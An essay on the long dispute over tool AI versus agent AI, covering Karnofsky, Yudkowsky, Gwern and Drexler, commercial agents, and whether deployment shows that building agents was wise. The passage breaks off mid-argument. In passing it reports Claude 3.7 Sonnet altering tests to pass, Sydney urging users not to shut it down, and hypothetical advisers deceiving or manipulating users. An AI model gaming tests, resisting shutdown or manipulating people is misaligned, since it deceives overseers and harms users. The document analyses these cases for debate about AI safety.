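# What deployment can and cannot settle in the dispute over building AI agents

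## Tool AI, agent AI and the ways a dispute can end

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for advanced artificial intelligence. A tool AI produces information or plans for people, who decide whether to act on them. An agent AI (usually just "agent") selects and carries out actions toward a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. For over a decade, researchers argued about which design developers would choose and which they should choose. Developers then built agents, which were ordinary commercial products by late 2026. Whether that ends the dispute depends on what the dispute was about and what counts as ending it.

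### Showing the route and driving the car

Navigation software is the usual example of "tool AI", a term Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, repeats his example. Google Maps uses complex algorithms to plot a route, then shows it to the user and leaves the driving to them. If the same software also controlled the steering wheel and pedals, it would be an agent. The route calculation could be identical in both cases, but the two differ in who acts on the route and how many chances a person has to reject it before the car follows it.

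The same literature also uses the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. If a driver asks a navigation oracle for the quickest way to the airport, it might reply "take the ring road". In daily use this is hard to tell from a tool, since a person still does the driving. But "oracle" describes only the system's output and leaves open how the system chooses its answers. An oracle could in principle use its answers to pursue a goal of its own. For example, it might recommend the ring road because drivers who take it come back with more questions. Among other things, the two sides disagreed about whether a very capable tool could turn out to be an oracle of that kind.

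### Degrees of agency

Between the map on the dashboard and the car with no driver there are cars that keep to their lane, and cars that overtake once the driver has tapped a lever. AI products spread out in the same way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, decline to define "agent" at all. They look for four properties and require a product to have every one:

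- autonomy, which means making consequential decisions without continuous input from the user;
- goal complexity, which in practice means taking a high-level task and reliably making at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) without step-by-step instructions;
- interaction with an environment, which means permission to change things on a computer and a choice of tools for doing so;
- generality, which means coping with vague instructions and adapting to new tasks.

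The Index sets a higher bar than the definition used here. A driverless car plainly meets that definition, but it would fail the Index's generality requirement because it only drives.

Staufer and colleagues borrow a five-level scale for autonomy that names the user's role, from operator at Level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at Level 5. In a car, the Level 1 user would drive with some help, the Level 4 user would approve a toll road when the car proposed it, and the Level 5 user would only watch. The scale measures how much approval a system needs, but not how long it can work before it goes wrong or how much damage it could do in the meantime, which vary separately. A program that books a restaurant without asking has more autonomy than one that spends six hours rewriting a company's software and then waits for approval, but most people would worry more about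 the second program.

Many products operate at more than one level. According to Staufer and colleagues, a single chat window can range from plain question answering at Level 1 to autonomous actions on websites at Level 4, and users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation. The same underlying model often serves as both tool and agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions a user grants. Much of the original argument instead treated tools and agents as rival machines, of which the world would get one or the other.

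### What developers built

ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity both appeared in 2022. Their first versions returned text for a person to read, which makes them tools by the definition above, even if people acted freely on that text.

The step from there to agents came largely through "scaffolding". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for additional software that allows a model to plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, was an early and much-discussed example. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, so that the model broke a goal into steps, attempted one, read the result and chose the next. It was not very reliable, but it showed that a model trained to produce text could work as an agent to some extent when it was run in a loop and given tools to act with.

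Commercial products followed quickly. Of the 30 products in the Index, whose data run to the end of 2025, 24 first appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The 30 include ChatGPT and Perplexity, which began as chat products and added agentic features later. Staufer and colleagues sort the products into three groups, which differ considerably in how much they leave to the user.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy | Where a person can step in |
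|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 | Often between turns; some ask before editing files or running commands |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | Some ask before logins and payments; Perplexity's Comet offers no way to steer mid-task |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 while a customer designs them, often 3–5 once running | Mostly at the design stage; a new email can then set the agent off with nobody watching |

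The public site of the AI Agent Index (2025) lists 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy and reports that autonomy has risen along with the number of releases.

Agents also became more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably do some jobs that take a human programmer about thirty minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That figure was out of date by late 2026, when the strongest agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said the momentum of 2025 was continuing, and called the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. It also named doubts about reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to adoption.

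It is harder to say how many people use agents. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and the number has since passed a billion, but that includes people who only use chatbots. Staufer and colleagues cite a more relevant figure from a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That category includes even small pilot projects, and Staufer and colleagues warn that estimates of this sort are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

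The Index documents a surge in agents, but it cannot show what share of all AI use they account for, because its compilers selected products for being agents. Even among these 30 products, developers most often advertise research and information synthesis (12 products), just ahead of automating business workflows (11). Gathering information for a person to read is the work that advocates of tool AI had in mind. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents are widely available, increasingly autonomous and being tried in a great many organizations, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they have displaced tools.

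### How controversies end

Historians and philosophers of science call the end of a dispute its "closure". The standard collection on the subject is Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), *Scientific controversies*. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, complains that the word does not distinguish controversies that end in a final resolution from those that stop short of resolution or truth. Closure here means the end of active dispute, whether or not anyone has answered the question correctly.

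Beauchamp distinguishes five ways a dispute can end. The descriptions below follow *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005), a study of how scientific controversies end. The right-hand column applies them to tools and agents.

| Kind of closure | How the dispute ends | What it would have looked like here |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning decide the matter | A convincing demonstration that very capable tools do, or do not, turn into agents |
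| Consensus | Participants accept that the results so far are good enough, without a decisive argument | Most researchers come to regard agents as safe enough |
| Procedure | Participants complete a process designed in advance for ending the dispute | A panel hears both sides and rules |
| Natural death | People drop the question and move on to new problems | Researchers stop asking whether to build agents |
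| Negotiation | The parties settle on an ending that suits their interests | Developers and critics agree to keep agents out of certain uses |

Vallverdú adds a type he calls mimetic closure, in which one body adopts another's conclusion without checking it. When the US Food and Drug Administration moved against the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow within 72 hours, without running their own tests. From outside, this looks like several authorities reaching the same finding, when two of them were copying the first.

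The philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote the chapter after Beauchamp's, drew a simpler division. As Vallverdú describes it, a controversy reaches *resolution* when it is ended by epistemic factors, meaning the evidence and arguments that bear on whether a claim is true. It reaches *closure*, in McMullin's narrower use of the word, when something else ends it, such as a new law. It ends in *abandonment* when everyone forgets it, often because the participants have died. Vallverdú fairly finds the scheme too simple for real cases, but it contains the distinction that matters most for AI agents, between resolving a controversy and merely ending it.

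McMullin also insisted that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date, and more than an abstract relation between evidence and hypothesis. It exists only while substantial parts of a community see merit on both sides, so it can end without any change in the evidence.

Martin and Richards (1995), surveying research on scientific controversies, note that on the traditional view outside pressures can end a debate while the scientific issues remain undecided. They discuss Linus Pauling's claim that very large doses of vitamin C help against cancer. Two clinical trials at the Mayo Clinic came out negative, and on one reading those results ended the dispute. Martin and Richards also set out another reading, in which the medical establishment closed the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials. Denying him a platform does nothing to show that he was wrong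 about vitamin C, even though the trials are decent evidence that he was.

### Closure by deployment

A dispute reaches closure by deployment when it ends because one option has been built and widely used, not because one side won the argument. In McMullin's terms, this is closure rather than resolution.

The end of the dispute over whether to build AI agents most resembles what Beauchamp calls natural death, in which interest moves elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus treats managing the risks from agents as a key direction for research. That is a sensible response now that agents are widespread, but it doesn't address whether to build them. People who once asked that question now ask how to make agents safe. The resemblance to natural death is incomplete, because interest in agents has exploded while the sense that there is a choice about building them has faded.

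The other kinds fit less well. Consensus and negotiation both require agreement, but a company can release an agent while its critics still object. Deployment also does not follow a process that the critics accepted beforehand. Vallverdú mentions two further ideas that come closer. The sociologist Allan Mazur held that a public controversy closes once a political position is settled, whatever the state of the science. With agents, however, many separate commercial decisions can produce the outcome without any collective decision. Wiebe Bijker, who studied technologies, spoke of "stabilization", in which people keep modifying an artifact until they reach a "correct design". That describes the recent history of agents rather well, although a "correct" design in this sense is not necessarily a wise one.

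Deployment also differs from all of these in producing evidence. If a million people use a substance, we might learn whether it is harmful, which we can't learn from a law banning it. Saccharin, Vallverdú's main case, shows both the value of such evidence and its limits. European governments that had banned the sweetener put it back on sale during the two world wars, when sugar ran short. One writer observed in 1923 that prolonged wartime consumption had caused no apparent trouble. Bans returned between the wars anyway, and in the 1970s the safety question opened again, this time over cancer. A few years of wartime use could show that saccharin was not a quick poison, but very little about a slow disease that nobody was looking for. Mass use did not end the disputes over saccharin either, which lasted until 2000.

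Deployment also produces evidence mainly about the option that people chose. Each month of agents in use adds to what is known about agents but reveals almost nothing about how good tools would have become with the same money and talent.

A dispute can also close in one setting and stay open in another. *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, a chapter in the 1987 volume that applies Beauchamp's five kinds of closure to disputes in the Soviet Union, argues that history and politics undermine any attempt to find one method of closure for all places and times. A company choosing software may consider the question of agents settled, while a legislature deciding what to permit, or a researcher who thinks the next generation of systems will behave differently, may still consider it open.

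AI agents now exist. Some people had argued that nobody would need to build them, some that they would go wrong, and some that tool AI was enough and building agents was foolish. These are different claims, and the deployment of agents bears on each of them differently.

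## What each side predicted and what it advised

People who argued over tools and agents made four kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. A predictive claim is about what people will build, who will build it or when. A conditional technical claim is about how a design would behave if built. A feasibility claim is about what developers could have done instead, and a normative claim is about what they ought to build, or whether building something was wise. For example, "Carmakers will sell driverless cars by 2030" is predictive. "Driverless cars will misjudge cyclists in heavy rain" is a conditional technical claim, and someone who believes it can still expect the cars to sell well. The arrival of agents is very good evidence about some of the old predictions, but much weaker evidence about the other kinds of claim.

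### A tool by default

The idea of tool AI goes back to a phone call in May 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the Singularity Institute's work. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the Institute's concepts would apply to what happened. In the emails that followed, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published with the transcript, Karnofsky described a tool as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts from a fixed set of data what each possible action would lead to, scores the outcomes and picks the best action. Its last line reports that action to the user. A programmer could turn the tool into an agent just by replacing that line with one that carries out the action.

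Tallinn thought this made the design unstable. He asked whether it would be trivial to wrap such a program in a loop that keeps consulting it and acting on the results, and Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Twelve years later Auto-GPT did roughly that with GPT-4. Tallinn also expected groups with competing systems to want such a loop, because it would cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous owner of such a tool could probably take over the world using its advice alone.

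The following year, Karnofsky (2012) turned the idea into a public objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The passage on tools, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across more or less all intellectual work. Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". "Ought" here expresses a prediction, as in "the train ought to be here by six". He gave two reasons for it. Practically all software could run as a tool, and usually did. He also thought, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them, which a program can do before anyone acts.

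The same passage contains claims of the other three kinds. Karnofsky believed that a tool-AGI was possible, which is a feasibility claim. His conditional technical claim was that it would be "far more safe" than an agent, because a program that merely displays its results has no reason to trick anybody. His normative claim was that the Singularity Institute was wrong to focus on building a "Friendly" agent, one with carefully designed benevolent goals, when a safer approach was available. These claims can be true even if the prediction is wrong. Tools might still be safer if every company built agents. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and thought the point about tools was mistaken, but admitted that the Institute had never answered it clearly in writing.

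Karnofsky also answered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He replied that this would not vindicate the Institute, because somebody who launches an agent to grab power is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response to reckless builders would be security measures to stop them. Karnofsky had therefore allowed for the possibility that agents would be built, and their existence does not refute this part of his case. But he seems not to have pictured a company that races to build powerful AI and also spends heavily on making it safe. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he now describes Anthropic, where he works, in roughly those terms.

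Karnofsky's advice was also less absolute than "build tools, never agents". In a comment on the Institute's reply, he described a procedure in which developers would first write a program that computes a plan and prints it in readable form, with no code for carrying it out. They would question the program about the plan's effects, adjust it until the plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. Once the program reliably produced good plans, he wrote, "more automation may be called for". From the outside, the years from 2022 to 2026 look rather similar, with chatbots first and then products that asked for less and less approval. But Karnofsky's procedure made each step depend on confidence earned in the one before, and the order of the releases does not show whether developers had that confidence.

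### What could go wrong with a tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, answered later in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He made two points that matter here, one about how tools would behave and one about what people would build.

The first was that tools, which Yudkowsky called "planning oracles", have hidden dangers. "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and a programmer has to turn it into something a machine can calculate. He borrowed an example from a forum member in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will soon die whatever they do. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The prediction even counts as accurate, because it caused the death it predicted. A system scored on how good the outcome is may tell the user something false whenever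 doing so leads to a better score. Scoring it on the user's happiness creates an incentive to talk people into taking drugs.

A person can't always catch such problems by checking, either. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, biologists may be unable to confirm it by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky argued that passing a plan through a human removes less of the danger than it appears to, and that it takes specialists to find out how much. He did not say that any particular failure was certain.

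This argument is about tools, so the record of deployed agents barely tests it. When an agent deletes the wrong files, we learn little about whether an equally capable adviser would mislead the people it advised.

Yudkowsky's second point was that Karnofsky had misjudged what software normally does. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Factory robots move on their own, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software gives advice because the part they see is the part that interacts with them. Developers keep a person involved when that person's judgment is useful enough to justify it, and more often than not it isn't.

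Karnofsky counted whole applications, from Google Maps to the question-answering system Watson, and asked whether each could run as a tool, while Yudkowsky counted lines of code and asked whether they wait for permission. Neither is obviously the right comparison for AGI. Memory allocation is a weak counterexample because it takes little judgment. Trading programs are a much better one because they make difficult decisions and act on them. Yudkowsky's explanation in terms of costs has held up better than either count, because it gives a reason for the balance between tools and agents to shift as machines improve.

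He did not predict that agents would win. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, and denied only that it was the obvious one. Some commenters did make that prediction. One wrote, under the repost of Karnofsky's objection, that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long", arguing that agents are faster and more capable.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The pseudonymous writer Gwern turned that intuition into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the unchanged parts take up a growing share of the total time, which limits the overall gain.

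Gwern applies this to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Better software can never make such a program more than twice as fast. If *h* is the person's share of the delay and engineers make everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). As *k* grows, (1 − *h*)/*k* shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/*h*, which is two when *h* is one half.

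The argument becomes stronger as the software improves. The figures below are for a case where the person and the program each initially take one second per decision.

| Program's speed | Delay with a person checking | Overall speed-up so far | Delay with nobody checking | Further gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2 seconds | None | 1 second | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.1 seconds | 1.8 times | 0.1 seconds | 11 times |
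| 100 times faster | 1.01 seconds | 1.98 times | 0.01 seconds | 101 times |

At the start, dismissing the overseer would double the firm's speed, but once the program is a hundred times faster, dismissing the overseer would make the firm about a hundred times faster. A firm might then accept an agent with somewhat worse judgment for its speed.

The calculation assumes that a person must approve every decision, that approval takes as long as before, and that the user is paying for speed. Trading fits those assumptions almost perfectly. But a one-minute check on a program that has worked for six hours adds little delay, and one person can approve many small actions at once. The law therefore gives a strong reason to expect agents where decisions are quick and numerous, and a much weaker one where they are slow and important.

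Gwern adds that overseers can make results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later the human players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But Gwern also attributes the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm, partly to having too few people overseeing the system. At the speed of automated trading, it is hard for anyone to understand a problem and step in before the losses mount. The same facts support both the prediction that firms will remove people and the worry about what happens when they do.

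The essay also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as quicker. It argues that a system will learn more if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that appeared in none of the human games in its data. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof concerns only ability, and being able to behave like a tool does not make an agent as safe as one.

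Gwern's forecast was also conditional. He wrote that regulation, unusual circumstances or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them would remain and people would prefer them unless they were "considerably worse". The commercial record since 2023 fits this forecast well. Researchers who still favor non-agentic designs have had to take the point seriously. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on the proposed Scientist AI, responds to the objection that competitors would overtake such a system.

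### Agents as one product among many

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a forecast that does not fit neatly into either camp. He expected advanced AI to take the form of services such as translation, design, driving and criticism of other systems' work, along with services that develop new services. Together they could do anything an AGI could do, without any single machine pursuing its own goals across the whole range of tasks. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

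Drexler said openly that the model both described what developers were doing and prescribed what they should do. He considered this fortunate, since people adopt safety advice more readily when it matches the industry's direction. But the advice becomes less persuasive if the industry changes direction, even if the safety reasons for it are still as good.

Drexler wrote that the practical reasons for developing AGI agents "appear surprisingly weak", because customers want tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and services can do them. By "AGI agent" he meant a self-modifying system with open-ended aims, and his services explicitly included agents that perform bounded tasks. A coding agent that fixes a fault and then stops is therefore both an agent as defined here and a service as Drexler defined it. Companies now compete to sell general-purpose agents, but this does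 not by itself refute his prediction. He was further off in expecting many specialized components, since developers have mostly used one general model in many roles.

Drexler's account of oversight also shows where Amdahl's law stops applying. In AI research, he distinguished *participation*, where a person acts inside the process and may delay it, from *guidance* (setting objectives and judging results) and *monitoring* (watching for trouble), which need not slow anything down. Outside research, he expected competition to give machines control of fast "tactical" decisions such as missile guidance and trading. He expected leaders to keep strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and leaders have time to choose among them. This is compatible with Gwern's trading example and suggests that the pressure to remove people varies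 a great deal with the kind of decision.

Drexler also answered part of Yudkowsky's worry about tools. Suppose treatment A is worth 10 points to a patient who follows it and treatment B is worth 8, but only half of patients would follow A while 95% would follow B. An adviser trained to get results will recommend B, because 0.95 × 8 is 7.6 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. It will also score better whenever its wording frightens more patients into compliance. If developers instead score it only on how patients fare *when they follow the advice*, it does best by recommending A, and manipulative wording doesn't raise its score. That removes one incentive for deception, but it doesn't rule out the fatal answer about the disease, which scores perfectly with any patient who believes it. Drexler acknowledged that avoiding such perverse suggestions depends on how well the system assesses its options. He also expected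 competition to favor advice that pleases people over advice that helps them.

### Scoring the "default picture" in 2012, 2023 and 2026

Whether Karnofsky's prediction was right depends on when one asks.

In 2012 there was no AGI to examine, so the bet on tool AI could be judged only by the evidence available at the time, which was mixed. Yudkowsky's list of people who did not regard tool AI as the obvious answer included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A commenter countered that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both thought tools were the most likely approach. Tool AI was a reasonable guess, but Karnofsky's examples did not justify making it everyone's default.

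In April 2023, when chatbots were widespread and Auto-GPT was new, West (2023) put the question to readers of a forum for effective altruists in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* They disagreed about nearly everything. JP Addison judged both sides "fairly wrong". He thought AI was far more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected such ability to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw, but after rereading Karnofsky he thought the narrower claim that AGI need not be an agent had predicted the world of 2023 rather well. What surprised him also counts against Gwern's technical claim, since language models had become much more capable by learning from text that other people had written.

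Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that these models predict human beings, who are "pretty agentic", and pointed to Sydney, a chatbot that had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Another commenter thought the distinction was confused, because any system that produces better plans than people do must be aiming at something, and whether it can also act makes little difference.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote that development was heading by default towards the agents the Singularity Institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. This is compatible with Addison's verdict, which covered only the systems that existed in April 2023.

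Kokotajlo also said he would admit defeat if, five years later, the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete", could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn as they went, and if no deliberate slowdown explained this. All of these conditions have to hold, and by late 2026 agents could do long software jobs on their own, so the test has in effect come out in his favor about a year and a half early.

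By then the default picture no longer described the leading products, though it still fitted research and information gathering, the uses developers advertised most often. What an agent can do also depends on the software it is connected to. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 pieces of software that agents can use and sorts them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. An agent with no software for acting is fairly close to Karnofsky's tool.

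Karnofsky's prediction is also hard to judge because it was about AGI, and people disagree about which systems count as AGI. He was right if the chatbots of 2023 were the first AGI, because they were tools, and wrong if the agents of 2026 were the first. If AGI has not arrived, his prediction cannot be tested yet.

The term "tool" is no more precise. Gwern argues that even Google Maps could count as a "secret agent", because Google constantly experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Under the definition used here it is still a tool, since the driver decides where to go. But leaving the decision to the user may not settle much, as YouTube's recommendations show. In 2019 one of the system's developers reported that switching from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had brought the largest single improvement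 in two years. The developer said this was because the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still choose what to click, but the system now chooses its suggestions partly for their effect on viewers.

### Did anyone say that nobody would build agents?

None of the main contributors to the debate made the unqualified claim that nobody would build agents. People sometimes simplify the debate by saying that one side did claim this and that somebody then built them.

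The closest thing to it is in the 2011 emails. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He later wrote, more carefully, that people do not connect software to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". That is a prediction about when and why people will make the connection, and it has done badly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported in the accompanying documentation that the model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, either by returning the answers that the tests expected or by altering the tests. Developers might reply that they were confident enough for the stakes, since bad code is seldom a catastrophe. But it is hard to describe them as "very confident" when there was a published account of the model cheating at the job it was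 for.

Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as a better than 99% chance that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that the restatement wasn't exactly his position but might be "close enough for our purposes". It is a very strong claim, because all three parts have to come true together.

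Drexler does not fit the simplification either. A few pages after calling the incentives weak, he wrote that AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people dreamed of building it.

### The claims and how they have fared

| Claim | Kind | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: AGI will by default be a tool | Predictive | Right about the first chatbots, wrong about the leading products now |
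| Karnofsky: people will connect AI to the world only once very confident that it is safe | Predictive | Mostly wrong |
| Gwern: people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse | Predictive | Largely right, though agents have not displaced tools |
| Drexler: incentives to build AGI agents are weak | Predictive | Wrong if it covers today's general-purpose agents, open if it means self-modifying ones |
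| Karnofsky: tools are far safer than agents | Conditional technical | Open, because nobody has built a tool and an agent of equal ability to compare |
| Yudkowsky: a planning oracle has hidden dangers | Conditional technical | Open, and agents barely test it |
| Gwern: agents learn better than tools | Conditional technical | Supported in games, but language models got further without acting than many people expected |
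| Tallinn: it is easy to turn a tool into an agent | Feasibility | Right, although making the agent reliable took longer |
| Karnofsky: a tool-AGI is possible | Feasibility | Plausible, given how much chatbots could do, but not shown for the most demanding work |
| Drexler: services can match anything an AGI agent could do | Feasibility | Open |
| Karnofsky: favor tools, and use security measures to stop unsafe agents | Normative | Deployment alone does not decide it |
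| Drexler: developers should keep to bounded services | Normative | Deployment alone does not decide it |

Nearly all the claims that have been clearly confirmed or refuted are predictions. The exception is Tallinn's claim about how easily a tool becomes an agent, which people could check by trying to turn one into the other.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about a different question, which was what AI experts were thinking. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the problem of giving machines the right values. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was likely one of those reasons. As he got to know the field, he stopped believing that experts had such reasons. His change of mind leaves open whether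 tools are safer.

### Expecting agents and opposing them

A person can correctly predict that companies will build agents and still think it a mistake to build them. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Singularity Institute's successor, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, explains that AI companies are making their systems agentic because it "makes business sense", since users want agents and investors are excited about them. That is close to Gwern's forecast, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They expect such an AI to be an agent, though one far more capable than a program that books restaurants.

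They also argue that engineers cannot produce docile tools merely by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If so, Karnofsky's original proposal would be harder to carry out. They cite cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that neither its users nor its developers had asked for. The example shows that training can produce unwanted behavior, but it is weaker evidence that docile tools cannot be built, since Anthropic was training that model to work as an agent.

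The same forecast has led to quite different advice. In 2012 the Singularity Institute hoped to build a Friendly agent itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection understood the reasoning to be that somebody would build an agent regardless, so someone had to try to build a friendly one first. By 2025 Yudkowsky was advising that nobody build superhuman AI. The spread of agents supports the forecast behind both recommendations, so we can't use it to judge which was better.

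Karnofsky expected AI to take the form of tools, and he now works for a company that builds agents. In the interview with Wiblin, he gives roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if people remain reckless, but he says humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible and taking far more risk than it should.

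## Why building agents does not show that building them was wise

Companies built agents, and people found them useful enough to buy. Without a further premise, these facts do not show that building agents was the right decision or that those who advised against it have lost the argument.

1. The spread of agents establishes what people did. Developers built them, and other people bought and used them.
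2. Calling the decision to build them wise involves a comparison with the alternatives. It means that building agents had a higher expected value than the other options or, on a different standard, that it was permissible.
3. Facts about what people did do not entail anything about how their options compared, unless some further premise connects the two.
4. So the spread of agents does not, by itself, show that building them was wise.

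The existence of agents does not entail that building them was wise or that it was a mistake. With the right extra premise, deployment could still be good evidence of wisdom, so the next step is to look for such a premise and check whether it is true.

### What "wise" means

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company can build either a tool or an agent. The tool is certain to be worth 4 points. The agent has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points and a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −200 points. The agent's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the tool is a much better choice. Yet a company that builds the agent has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and appearing to have chosen well.

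A decision is wise *ex ante* if the information available at the time justified it, whatever the outcome. It is wise *ex post* if it turned out well. A company that took an unjustified gamble and won was wise only ex post. "Wise" here means wise ex ante, because advice has to be given before anyone knows the result. This also means that each decision to build an agent has to be judged separately. Somebody who ran GPT-4 in a loop in 2023 had different information and took different risks from somebody who released a far more capable agent in 2026.

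Whether building an agent is wise also depends on whose gains and losses count, and the dispute over agents was mostly about everyone's. Suppose the company in the example can lose at most 20 points, because after that it is bankrupt and other people bear the rest. For the company, the agent is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 points, which is more than the tool's 4. Building the agent is then wise for the company even though it is foolish for everyone taken together.

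Whether building agents was wise also depends on what they are compared with. When Karnofsky gave his advice in 2012, he compared them with tools. A developer might instead compare building agents carefully with leaving the job to somebody reckless. Karnofsky and the developer could both be right, since they are answering different questions. Other possible comparisons are with releasing agents more slowly or with keeping to bounded tasks as Drexler recommended.

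Expected value is only one standard for judging the decision. Some people think nobody may risk strangers' lives without asking them, even at favorable odds. They could object to the agent in the example even if its expected value were positive.

### Hume's gap and two attempts to close it

The best-known statement of the worry about moving from facts to verdicts is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume observes that writers on morality begin by saying what *is* or *is not* the case about God or human affairs, then suddenly he finds "no proposition that is not connected with an ought, or an ought not." He thought this change was easy to miss but very important. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, a writer who introduces it should explain how it can follow from statements that do not contain it.

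The standard challenge to Hume's rule that facts alone never entail a value judgment comes from *The autonomy of ethics* (Prior, 1960), by the logician Arthur Prior, who had once defended the rule. His apparent counterexample also works for agents. Companies have built agents. Logic allows anyone to add an alternative to a true statement, so it follows that *either companies have built agents or building agents was wise*. If that sentence is a value judgment, then a value judgment follows from a fact. If it is factual, it can be combined with another factual statement, that companies have *not* built agents. Together they entail that building agents was wise, so a value judgment again follows from facts alone.

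The logic is valid, but it doesn't help defend the developers. The first route works equally well with "foolish" in place of "wise". The second needs the false premise that companies have not built agents. Anyone who accepted the either–or sentence only because agents exist would have no reason to keep accepting it after denying that they exist.

Pigden, in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics*, defends a repaired version of Hume's rule. A valid argument cannot have a moral conclusion if its premises contain no moral terms, except where the moral term is idle, as "wise" is in Prior's first route. This follows from the general feature of logic that nobody can get out of a valid argument what they have not put in. For the same reason, premises that never mention cheese yield no interesting conclusions about cheese. Pigden adds that the rule is less important than some philosophers have supposed,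 and in particular does not show that moral claims merely express attitudes. There could be a fact about whether building agents was wise, but it would not follow from the fact that companies built them.

John Searle's challenge is harder to dismiss. He argues from a description to an "ought". Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In suitable conditions, this means that Jones has promised. To promise is to take on an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation, and so, other things being equal, he ought to pay Smith five dollars.

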